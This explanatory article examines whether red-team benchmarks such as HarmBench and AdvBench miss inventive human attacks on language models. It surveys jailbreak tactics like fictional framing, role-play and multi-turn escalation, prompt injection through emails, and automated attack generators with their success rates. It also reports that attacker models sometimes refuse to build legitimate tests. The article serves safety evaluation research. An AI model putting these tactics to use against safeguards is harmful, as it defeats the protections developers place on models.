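# Do red-team benchmarks miss the creative attacks that people make on AI systems?

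## How red-team benchmarks are built, and the claim against them

Red teaming an AI system means deliberately trying to make it fail in order to find its weaknesses. In a red-team benchmark, researchers do this in a repeatable way by sending a model a defined set of attacks and reporting how often they work. People use the percentage to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard has helped. Critics say that most of the attacks come from templates or other language models, and that real attackers are more inventive. If the critics are right, a model can get a good score and still be easy to break.

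According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), red teaming began in the US military's Cold War simulations of the 1960s, which were meant to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. With language models, the attacker mostly just types. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red teaming, where people write the prompts and talk to the model, from automated red teaming, where models or templates produce the prompts. Many projects use both.

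A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The user might put the request inside a piece of fiction, or claim a profession that would justify it. A tactic is a general way of disguising or pressing a request, such as role-play or a false pretext.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. The hidden text redirects what the model does, and the victim is usually the user. For example, an assistant asked to sort an inbox may follow instructions hidden in one of the messages.

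### Two beginnings in 2022

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. The researchers told them to rely on creativity and avoid obvious profanity. At each turn, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the attempt from 0 to 4. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, making the dataset several times the size of the comparable public one before it.

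Not all of the attacks were inventive. Workers were paid by the task, and some wrote one sentence with blanks and filled them in again and again. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. A large set of human-written attacks can also miss a tactic. Ganguli and colleagues admit that their own informal attempts turned up role-play attacks that are not in the published data.

Earlier the same year, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had automated the attacks. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to flag offensive answers. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. When the researchers trained the question-writing model by rewarding it for offensive replies, the rate passed 40% in the most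 aggressive setting. But 78% of the questions in that setting contained the word "invisible". The model was repeating variations of one successful question, about what somebody would do if nobody could see them.

Other researchers followed with their own attacks and tested them in different ways. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine evaluation setups for automated attacks, so the results were barely comparable. They built HarmBench to replace these setups with a single one.

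### How HarmBench works

The models HarmBench first tested date from 2023, so its published scores no longer describe the systems people use. Its design still matters because so much later work builds on it. According to *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), more than 5,700 papers cite HarmBench, the older dataset AdvBench or their main offshoots.

The makers of a benchmark first have to decide which harms count. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, which they used to choose seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and a catch-all they call general harm.

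HarmBench's behaviours are the harmful things the test asks for, stated plainly. Several of the authors wrote all 510 by hand. Two hundred are short requests that stand on their own, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. The authors dropped or changed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, such as a request for encryption code. They also wanted a good share of the behaviours to be things a search engine could not supply. To check this, one of them took 20 behaviours from each of several datasets and spent ten minutes searching for them on Google. The search turned up half of the AdvBench sample and none of HarmBench's behaviours with context.

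An attack method turns a behaviour into a test case by producing an attack prompt, the text sent to the model. HarmBench's first release included 18 methods. Some search for strings of characters that make a model more likely to comply, and others use a second language model, the attacker model, to rewrite the request. One method inserts the behaviour into fixed jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online. The simplest, Direct Request, sends the behaviour unchanged.

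The researchers then run the test cases on the target model. HarmBench has the model produce 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), always choosing the most probable next one, so that the same prompt gets the same answer. Earlier studies cut answers off at different lengths, and with the word-matching judges of the time, the length alone could change the score by up to 30%.

A judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. HarmBench's main judge is a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for the job. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time on a validation set, against 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge from earlier work. For copyright, a separate program checks whether the protected text appears. HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if it does it badly, such as by writing malicious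 code with bugs. This stops a model from looking safe merely because it is incompetent. Vague or very short answers do not count.

Last comes the attack success rate, or ASR. For a behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* and a target model *f*, HarmBench defines it as

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

Here *x*₁ to *x*_N are the test cases the method produced for the behaviour, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's response to test case *x*ᵢ, and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The ASR is the share of test cases that succeeded.

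### The request and its disguise

The behaviours in HarmBench are deliberately plain requests, so any ingenuity in the test comes from the attack methods. Mazeika and colleagues state that they treat rephrasing as a possible part of the attacker's method and keep it out of the list of behaviours.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) puts the same idea in mathematical form. The attacker applies a transformation τ to a base prompt *P*, and the model receives the new prompt *P*′ = τ(*P*). If the attacker sends the base prompt unchanged, τ(*P*) = *P*.

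The same HarmBench behaviours can produce very different scores depending on the attack. When the 200 standard behaviours were sent unmodified to the GPT-4 Turbo model that OpenAI released in November 2023, they succeeded 7.0% of the time. With prompts that an attacker model had refined against GPT-4 beforehand, they succeeded 81.9% of the time, according to the same judge. A HarmBench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the attack is named, and a critic who finds the list of behaviours naive still has to examine the attacks used with it.

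The templates that people had written did worse than the bare request, at 1.5%. This doesn't show that people are poor attackers, because HarmBench's "human" baseline uses fixed templates that nobody adjusts when the model refuses. OpenAI may well also have trained its model against templates that were already all over the internet.

### What the percentage counts

Even when everyone agrees on the attacks, an ASR can be calculated in more than one way. In an invented example, a team tests a model with six attack methods on 200 behaviours, using one prompt for each pairing, for a total of 6 × 200 = 1,200 test cases. The methods succeed on 10, 14, 8, 6, 12 and 10 behaviours, or 60 successes in all, so the ASR per test case is 60 / 1,200 = 5%. The methods do not all succeed on the same behaviours, and at least one method succeeds on 40 of the 200. The ASR per behaviour is therefore 40 / 200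 = 20%.

Both figures describe the same runs. The 5% is the chance that an attack picked at random from the set works. The 20% is closer to the success rate of an attacker who tries every method in the set. If the team adds a seventh method that never works, the ASR per test case drops to 60 / 1,400, about 4.3%, although the model has not changed, and the ASR per behaviour stays at 20%. If someone outside the team knows a trick that would work on half of the behaviours, neither figure will reflect it unless a method in the set resembles it.

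Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often mix up quantities like these. In their account, an ASR estimates a probability that is meaningful only once someone has specified what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker draws on, and what the attacker knows and what resources they have. Studies often jump from a loose idea of "safety" to a dataset and a percentage, so a low ASR has no clear meaning beyond the particular attacks that produced it.

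*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how much known jailbreak techniques reduce a model's safety. Each model is tested on 264 plain prompts in eleven categories of harm, then on the same prompts with the techniques applied. The resilience gap is the drop in the share of safe responses. Across eight models whose weights are public, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

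Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including mistakes by the automated judges. Another is that a model may recognise the format of a well-known jailbreak and refuse, whatever the request inside. Such a model would do well on any set of familiar attacks but might still fail against an unfamiliar one.

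### Four claims in one complaint

A workable definition of a creative attack is a successful attack that uses a tactic absent from the list or data used to build the benchmark. Creativity is therefore relative to a benchmark, and an attack stops being creative once somebody adds its tactic to the set. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that when OpenAI tested its image generator DALL-E 3, it took prompts from human red-teamers, had GPT-4 write more like them, and kept the result as an automated test.

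The complaint itself bundles together four claims, which need different evidence. Some of them could be true while others are false.

One criticism is that the items do not read like real attacks. Golchin and Wetter argue that the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench overuse triggering cues, words or phrases so openly harmful or sensitive that they prompt a refusal by themselves, and that even barely skilled attackers seldom write like that. Anyone can check this against the text of the datasets. But what is true of the behaviours is not automatically true of the attack prompts, since in HarmBench the disguise is added later. It may be true of some prompts, such as those made from a template, which contain the behaviour word for word, including its cues.

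Another claim is that benchmarks omit whole tactics, however realistically the attacks they include are worded. An attack success rate (ASR) is an average over the techniques in a benchmark, so it cannot reveal a weakness to a technique the benchmark omits, as *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, points out. Adding more items of the same sort does not help. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which sorts prompt injections along nine dimensions, explains that a large benchmark can cover less of the range of attacks than a smaller one if its samples are clustered in a narrow part of it.

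*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) audits HarmBench and two prompt-injection benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, using a grid of 24 cells, each of which pairs a kind of target with a kind of technique. Together the three benchmarks covered only 6 cells, and HarmBench shared none with the other two. This result depends on how the grid's categories are defined. HarmBench was not designed to test prompt injection, and an empty cell may represent an attack that hardly anybody tries. The coverage that matters for safety is the share of attacks a system will face that resemble something in the benchmark, and estimating it requires data on what attackers do.

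Critics also claim that a low ASR fails to predict resistance to human attackers. This matters because a benchmark with stilted wording and obvious gaps could still be useful if the models that did well on it also resisted attacks by people. Ganguli and colleagues found an early hint that the critics are right. In their previous work, which used static tests (tests with prompts fixed in advance), prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it noticeably less toxic. Against live red-teamers, the prompted model did no better than a plain one. They suggest this may be because fixed prompts are less adversarial than a person in conversation. This is a single comparison on models from 2022, and the two tests differed in more than the presence of a person. Still, it is the right kind of evidence because it compares a model's results on fixed prompts with its results against people.

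The boldest claim is that automation cannot find the attacks that people find. If this is true, generating more prompts will never make up for the missing attacks, and every serious benchmark needs people. Mazeika and colleagues start from nearly the opposite worry, that manual red teaming scales badly and people alone cannot explore the full range of situations a model may encounter.

The results of Perez and colleagues do not fully support either side. In one setting, their trained model wrote questions about as difficult and varied as those that paid human adversaries wrote for an earlier dataset. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19% of the model's, which Perez and colleagues took as a sign that people and models focus on different failures. This finding is weaker than the claim requires, because people may find different failures without finding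 any that a machine could not, and a tactic may be absent from a benchmark only because nobody told the attacker model to try it. Ganguli and colleagues left a direct comparison of the two approaches to future work. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people and attacker models the same target systems, the same goals and a comparable budget, then compare what they find.

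## How attack prompts are generated automatically, and what that leaves out

A program that writes attacks can only produce those that its starting material and search procedure allow. Its design therefore rules out some attacks, and researchers can identify these without testing human attackers. Five methods of generating attacks are common: filling templates, mutating existing prompts, having an attacker model revise its prompt after a failure, training the attacker model by reinforcement learning, and running a search that rewards variety. Real systems often combine them.

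### Templates and seed prompts

Template filling needs only a list of behaviours and a list of templates. A program puts every behaviour into every template and sends the resulting prompts to the target model. With 200 behaviours and 50 templates it makes 10,000 prompts, but they contain at most 50 ways of disguising a request. The program can't produce a tactic that nobody wrote into a template, adjust a prompt after a refusal, or leave the harmful behaviour unnamed.

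Mutation starts from seed prompts, which are existing attacks or plain requests. A program or a language model rewords a seed, shortens it or splices it with another one, and sends the new version to the target. Versions that do better become the seeds for the next round, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. GPTFuzzer, for example, mutates jailbreak templates that people wrote, according to *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025). A search like this moves in small steps, so it will probably miss an attack that needs two changes if neither helps without the other, because it discards versions with only one of them.

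Diao and colleagues also compared the embeddings of generated attacks with those of their seeds. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Several well-known methods produced prompts whose embeddings were very close to those of the seeds. Some of that closeness is unavoidable, since a disguised request must still be for the same thing, but it means that these methods rarely produce prompts about subjects outside the seed list.

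### Attacker models that revise after a failure

The next kind of generator starts with one behaviour and an instruction telling the attacker model what to achieve. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker model then uses the prompt, answer and score to write its next version. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the number of attempts reaches a limit. PAIR and TAP, two widely used methods of this type, need access only to the target's answers and work on one task at a time (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024, *Rainbow Teaming*).

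The attacker model isn't limited to a list, so it could in principle write any prompt, but it starts with whatever its training makes most likely and stops at the first success. This shows that somebody can break the target, but not how many other attacks would work, so a developer who fixes that one attack may leave many others open.

Some methods store the tactics that worked and reuse them. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* that one such method found only a few dozen new tactics over many trials. Even so, this is evidence that a machine can come up with some tactics by itself.

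### Reinforcement learning and the pull of what worked

With reinforcement learning, researchers train the attacker model itself. They start with a set of behaviours, an attacker model, a target and a judge. In each round, the attacker model writes a batch of attacks, the judge marks the target's answers, and a training step makes the successful attacks more likely in the next round. Training ends after a set number of updates or when the budget runs out.

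One common version has the attacker model write a group of attacks on the same behaviour and gives each attack *i* a score called its advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, *r̄* is the group's average and *σ* is its standard deviation. Suppose 4 attacks in a group of 16 work. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Suppose also that three of the successes present the request as fiction and the fourth uses a new tactic. The formula doesn't reward novelty, so all four get the same score, and the training step reinforces fiction three times as strongly as the new tactic. If all 16 attacks fail, every score is zero, so the attacker model learns nothing from the behaviours that require a new tactic.

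The DeepMind attacker model from 2022 that kept using the word "invisible" was an early case of this. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect more carefully in three training runs. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that was also trained against the attacks. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 test behaviours, and Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same behaviour.

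After 24 updates this spread was 37% to 39% smaller than before training, while the share of behaviours on which the first attack worked rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical or fictional framing accounted for none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three rounds. These figures are somewhat uncertain because a program assigned the labels with no human check, and because the attacks also grew longer, which by itself tends to bring embeddings closer together. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the spread was 28% to 32% smaller.

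A follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tested whether the attacks narrow because the target learns to refuse more of them, leaving fewer that work. In one run the target was left untrained, and the attacks still narrowed, and did so sooner. They had lost half of their spread by the twelfth update, compared with 11% when the target was also learning. By the twenty-fourth update, both runs had lost nearly half.

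Late in these two runs, at least 80% of the attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with other openings still worked about half the time, against roughly 60% for the most common opening, so training had made attacks rarer that were almost as good. Tava had only one run per condition, so the exact timing could be chance, but the direction matches the earlier runs, where the successful attacks were less varied than the whole batch in all 72 updates. Each round of training therefore favours a narrower set of attacks than the attacker has just produced.

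Reinforcement learning misses tactics that the attacker model rarely writes at the start of training, because they never earn a reward. It also drops tactics that work slightly less often than the tactic the model uses most.

### Search that rewards variety

Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan and colleagues at Meta and two British universities, is designed to find varied attacks. It keeps a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspelling, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. In each round, the program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's risk and style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to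 the prompt already in the cell. The program keeps whichever prompt led to the more unsafe answer in that cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues stopped after 2,000 rounds, when about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% against two others. The similarity filter kept the prompts varied but lowered the success rate. Without it, 99% of the prompts worked, but many were near copies of one another, and a score for overlapping wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

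The method can't find styles beyond the ten that the researchers chose in advance. The researchers also wrote by hand the examples that show the rewriting model what each style looks like. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later variant, criticises the original for a smaller limitation, keeping only one prompt per cell. If two quite different attacks belong in the same cell, the original method discards the weaker one.

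One of their experiments suggests that low scores can overstate safety. They trained a Llama 2 model to refuse prompts from 12 of these grids and tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. Then they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, using the same ten styles as before, and 39% of the new prompts worked. A team relying only on the 300 prompts would have called the model almost unbreakable.

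### OpenAI's attempt at attacks that are both varied and effective

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) that automated red teamers often either repeat known strategies or produce new attacks that don't work. In the accompanying research paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by splitting the task into two parts.

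First, a language model produces a long list of varied goals. Those goals don't have to work as attacks. For each one, the language model also writes a yes-or-no question that a judge can use to tell whether the target did that particular thing. Second, reinforcement learning trains an attacker model to reach these goals. The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts in view, and earns more if the new attempt differs from the old ones. (This is not a conversation with the target, which gets each attempt separately.)

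Because the goals already differ from each other, comparing whole embeddings would mostly pick up differences of subject. Beutel and colleagues subtract the part of the embedding that reflects the goal and compare what remains, which they take to be the style. The variety reward for a new attempt is 1 minus its similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. For later attempts they multiply this by the reward for success and by a factor that favours short prompts, since an attacker can fake variety by adding random text. Multiplying favours attacks that do reasonably well on both success and variety. In an invented case, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both earns 0.36.

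They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo. In the table below, success is the share of attacks that drew an answer OpenAI's moderation model flagged as unsafe. Higher variety figures mean the attacks differ more from one another.

| Method | Variety overall | Variety of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
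| Reinforcement learning with an older "curiosity" reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goal-specific rewards, single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goal-specific rewards, repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, with the reward for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The first two rows show the trade-off most clearly, and the method in the last row gives up 17 points of success for much more variety. However, the 79% counts any answer that the moderation model flagged. The rate was only 15% for single attempts and 3% for repeated ones when the researchers checked whether the target had done the specific thing the attacker was assigned to obtain. The attacker had mostly learned to get unsafe answers while ignoring its assigned goal. The variety figures are also questionable. The curiosity method scored as moderately varied, but its attacks were "fairly uniform to the human eye".

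However the attacker is tuned, it can earn its bonus with a tactic that has been public for years, because the bonus is for attacks that differ from the attacker's own earlier attempts.

Later papers report similar gains. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains attackers for conversations of several messages, claims 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as its strongest rival. But it recognises strategies with a fixed list, which its developers acknowledge can't take in new ones as they emerge. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a reward for variety slightly lowered the attacker's success in the domain it had trained on and improved its success elsewhere. With some settings, the reward also made training collapse, and the researchers could not say why. *DiveR-CT* (2024) had already warned that rewards based on past attacks can help at first and then fade as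 training goes on.

### Trillions of combinations of known tactics

Another way to get variety is to collect tactics from people. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) did this in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, using two public collections of conversations between users and chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They took the conversations with a single user message that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. They sent those messages to a model with light safety training and kept the ones whose answers a judge model rated harmful, about 16,850 prompts.

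The researchers read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. They had GPT-4 go through the whole set, marking the tactics it could match to the list and describing any others. It returned 105,438 items, which a clustering program sorted into 5,688 groups. Some of the tactics, such as phrasing a request humorously or putting a content warning in front of it, had not appeared in earlier catalogues.

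Jiang and colleagues present the tactics in users' chat logs as more varied than those automated methods produce. PAIR's attacks contained 162 groups of tactics and TAP's 149, but those counts come from about 400 prompts each, against nearly 17,000 for the chat logs. PAIR had slightly more groups per prompt than the chat logs (0.41 against 0.34), but that comparison favors the smaller sample, because new groups get rarer as a sample grows. A more reliable difference is that users' prompts combined more tactics, averaging 6.3 each, against 4.6 or 4.7 for the automated methods.

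WildTeaming generates an attack by picking a few tactics at random and having a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two filters remove rewrites that have drifted off the subject or lost their harmful content. On HarmBench, WildTeaming and PAIR had similar attack success rates against the Vicuna model, 93.1% and 94.3%, when one success per behaviour was enough. That measure hides a large difference in how many different attacks each method can find. The researchers also measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five different successful attacks among 30 candidates. Averaged over those five rates, WildTeaming scored 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%.

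The collection that WildTeaming's developers released has since served other projects. Zymet and colleagues, at the bank Capital One, used 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 tactics from it. If each attack combines one query with an ordered pair of tactics, the number of possible instructions is

50,500 × 13,311 × 13,311 ≈ 8.9 trillion

No human team could write 8.9 trillion attack prompts, but all of them combine the same 13,311 tactics. A new tactic would add about 1.3 billion combinations, and testing all the existing ones would not reveal any attack that depends on it.

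A combination of familiar tactics can still be new in a useful way, because two tactics may work together where each fails alone. The language model that writes the final prompt may also add something that wasn't in either tactic. But recombination alone doesn't produce a creative attack, because it adds no new tactic.

The chat logs provide a limited sample of attacks too. The mining left out conversations of several messages. It also left out anything the moderation filter failed to flag, which may include the best-disguised attacks. The prompts came from users in two chat collections, who may have little in common with a criminal group or a state intelligence service.

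### Learning which combinations work

In WildTeaming, a success has no influence on the next draw of combinations. Adaptive Instruction Composition, Zymet and colleagues' method, adds a small neural network that learns from the results. In each round, the program draws 500 random combinations. The network estimates how likely each one is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a score at random from the resulting range. The program uses the combination with the highest score. Unfamiliar combinations have wide ranges, so they sometimes score highest, which keeps the search from narrowing too early. A language model then writes the attack, the target answers, a judge marks the answer, and the network updates. The program never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

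Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds against each of three open models, using one tactic per attack. They compared random combination with a setting that favours breadth and one that favours success. Against Llama-3-70B, random combination worked in 8.8% of rounds, and its successful attacks drew on 876 different tactics. The figures were 15.5% and 1,414 for the breadth setting, and 45.0% and 2,933 for the success setting. The success setting used the most tactics, but it also had five times as many successes as random combination, and its attacks resembled one another more closely. On HarmBench, after training, the method broke Llama-3-70B on 93.4% of behaviours and Mistral-7B on all of them, with up to 150 attempts at each behaviour.

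The researchers grouped the tactics that had worked against Llama-3-70B into nine families, including fictional framing, role-play and obfuscation. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that these families match categories already documented in the WildTeaming collection, and concludes that the method finds known kinds of weakness more efficiently. This is largely what the method's developers wanted. They argue that safety teams need a search that reliably covers documented tactics, and they accept that methods that learn tactics from scratch might find something new.

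### Personas in place of seeds

AutoRed tries to do without seed prompts. It gives the attacker model a persona, a short description of a person's job and point of view, and the model writes a harmful request as that person might put it. The personas come from a large collection that language models compiled from web text. The researchers first tried a small batch of prompts on six modest open models and gave each prompt one point for every model that answered unsafely. They used these results to train a verifier, a model that predicts the score from the prompt alone. They could then produce prompts in bulk, keep those with a predicted score of 5 or 6, and send the rest back to the attacker model for rewriting.

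The 820 prompts with the top score drew unsafe answers from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time. Diao and colleagues compare this with "human red teaming" sets, for which the rates were mostly below 5%. Those sets consist mainly of undisguised requests, so the low rates don't show that people write weak attacks. GPT-4o recognised more than 99% of the prompts in every human set as harmful when simply asked whether they were.

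By the researchers' measure, the AutoRed prompts are also more varied than those of five earlier methods. Much of that variety seems to come from subject matter, since a pharmacist and a building engineer ask about different things. But the successful prompts, as Diao and colleagues describe them, tend to use a similar tactic, presenting a harmful topic as a professional's technical question in a realistic setting. Removing the seeds widened the range of requests far more clearly than the range of tactics. The verifier narrows the set again, since it selects for prompts that resemble those that worked on the first six models.

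### Refusals, single messages and judges

Attacker models can also refuse to attack, because developers train them to turn down harmful requests and a request for a jailbreak looks like one. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped build a red-teaming agent at the security firm Dreadnode, said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the agent sometimes refuses to assemble legitimate tests. Well-aligned models refuse most in sensitive areas such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a gap in testing does the most damage. The team's published case study used Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge.

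OpenAI's researchers avoided the problem by starting from an attacker model without safety training. A company can do that with its own models, but an outside tester has to find a capable model that will write attacks. Diao and colleagues chose Mistral Large because it follows instructions well and has weaker safeguards, and they expect such models to become harder to find. If so, testers may end up using weaker models to attack stronger ones. Dheekonda also told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better on novel attacks and long, context-heavy deception. That is his impression as a developer, as his team has made no formal comparison.

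Format is another restriction. Rainbow Teaming, WildTeaming, AutoRed and the attackers in Tava's experiments all send the whole attack in one message, so they can't build up trust over several messages or begin with something innocent and move on step by step. Some automated tools do include multi-message attacks. Dreadnode's agent used one called Crescendo against Meta's Llama Scout and succeeded on every goal, but it picked Crescendo from a catalogue that people had compiled.

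Judges affect the search as well as the final score. When a judge marks a successful attack as a failure, perhaps because the harmful answer comes in an unusual form, the generator moves away from that attack. This seems more likely with unfamiliar attacks, though hardly anyone has measured how often it happens. False successes are easier to document. In a cybersecurity test in the Rainbow Teaming study, the automated evaluation rated every generated prompt a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%. In another test in the study, one judge model counted 8 successful prompts out of 1,000, while another, using different criteria, counted 66. A generator trained with either judge would learn to produce prompts that the judge counts as successes, including those it counts wrongly.

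### Estimating how much is still unseen

A benchmark's developers may want to know how many tactics their collection still lacks. Statisticians have a simple tool for questions like this, the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If *n* is the number of attacks in a sample and *N*₁ is the number of tactics that appear in it exactly once, then

chance that the next attack uses an unseen tactic ≈ *N*₁ / *n*

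In an invented sample of 200 attacks, each with one main tactic, 30 tactics appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attack will use a tactic not seen in the sample is 30 / 200 = 15%. The reasoning is that if one of the 200 attacks is treated as the next to arrive, its tactic looks new only if none of the other 199 uses it, which is true of 30 attacks. The estimate depends on how finely the attacks are sorted, because broad labels leave fewer tactics that appear only once. It also assumes that the next attack comes from the same source as the sample.

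That last assumption causes trouble with generated attacks. In Zymet and colleagues' test of random combination against Mistral-7B, 2,521 successful attacks used 2,293 different tactics. At least 2,065 of those tactics must therefore have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is at least 2,065 / 2,521, or 82%. In fact, 83% of the 13,311 tactics in the collection had not yet appeared among the successes. The estimate is close, but it describes only tactics that were already on the researchers' list.

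A narrow generator gives the opposite impression. Suppose a program fills ten templates with 20 behaviours each, making 200 attacks in which every tactic appears 20 times and none appears only once. The estimate is then 0%, which is correct for the program because it will never produce an eleventh template, but a human attacker may use one.

To estimate how often people will try a new kind of attack, researchers need a sample of attacks by people, preferably the people they are worried about. The chat logs behind WildTeaming are closer to such a sample than any generator's output, but an estimate from them would apply only to single messages that a moderation filter had already caught.

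## Evidence from the text of the datasets

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter tested the complaint that benchmark items do not read like real attacks. They analysed the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench, then had a language model reword the requests and measured how often ten other models complied. The rewording had a very large effect, but this result supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw.

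### Where AdvBench came from

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench to test an attack that adds a string of characters to a request to make a model comply. The researchers needed requests that models normally refuse, so they wrote some by hand and had an uncensored version of Vicuna, an open model, generate more like them. The part of AdvBench that Golchin and Wetter analysed contains 520 short instructions.

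In the 2023 paper, the plain instructions served only as a baseline for how often models complied without an attack. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 refused them all. When the researchers tried several of their attack strings on each request, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% and GPT-4 with 46.9%. Blunt wording was no drawback, because the test needed requests that models would refuse without an attack.

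Many of the instructions are alike, perhaps because a language model that has to produce more items like a handful of examples tends to repeat itself. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports 24 slight variations on a request for help building a bomb. Another 19 instructions mention insider trading and 17 mention a government database, yet the set has little on many large-scale risks, such as biological weapons.

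Later benchmarks reuse some of these items. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced the StrongREJECT benchmark, which takes 25 of its 313 requests from AdvBench. *JailbreakBench* (2024) takes 18 of its 100 behaviours from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or an earlier collection that became part of it.

### The most frequent phrases

Golchin and Wetter combined AdvBench with HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours and listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. Many were triggering cues, which they divide into two kinds. Inherent cues are openly harmful or sensitive, such as "steal" or "commit identity theft". Contextual cues are harmless words that become suspicious in a harmful request, such as "without getting caught" or "step-by-step instructions".

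The researchers conclude that the items look designed to trigger a refusal. The inherent cues, which are words that name the harm, are weak evidence for this. The researchers removed common words and instruction verbs such as "write" and "create" before counting, so these cues would dominate any list of plainly stated harmful requests. The contextual cues, such as mentions of getting caught, are stronger evidence because a request for help with a theft doesn't need them.

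### Near-copies

To look for near-copies, the researchers computed an embedding for each item in a dataset and compared every pair. They counted an item as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other item reached a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise. Because there is no agreed threshold, they ran the same procedure on random samples of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, each the same size as the corresponding safety dataset.

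At a similarity threshold of 0.85, where 1 would mean identical embeddings, about 11% of AdvBench items were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. Even at 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench items had a near-copy, and at 0.99 more than 11% did. HarmBench had much less duplication, with 84% of its items unique at 0.85, compared with 96.5% of the GSM8K sample it was measured against.

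The 11% figure understates how much of AdvBench is useful, because one item from each group of near-copies is still worth keeping. When Golchin and Wetter kept one item per group, using a threshold of 0.9, 207 of the 520 items remained. The same threshold removed none of the 200 HarmBench behaviours. Duplication is therefore a serious defect in AdvBench and a minor one in HarmBench.

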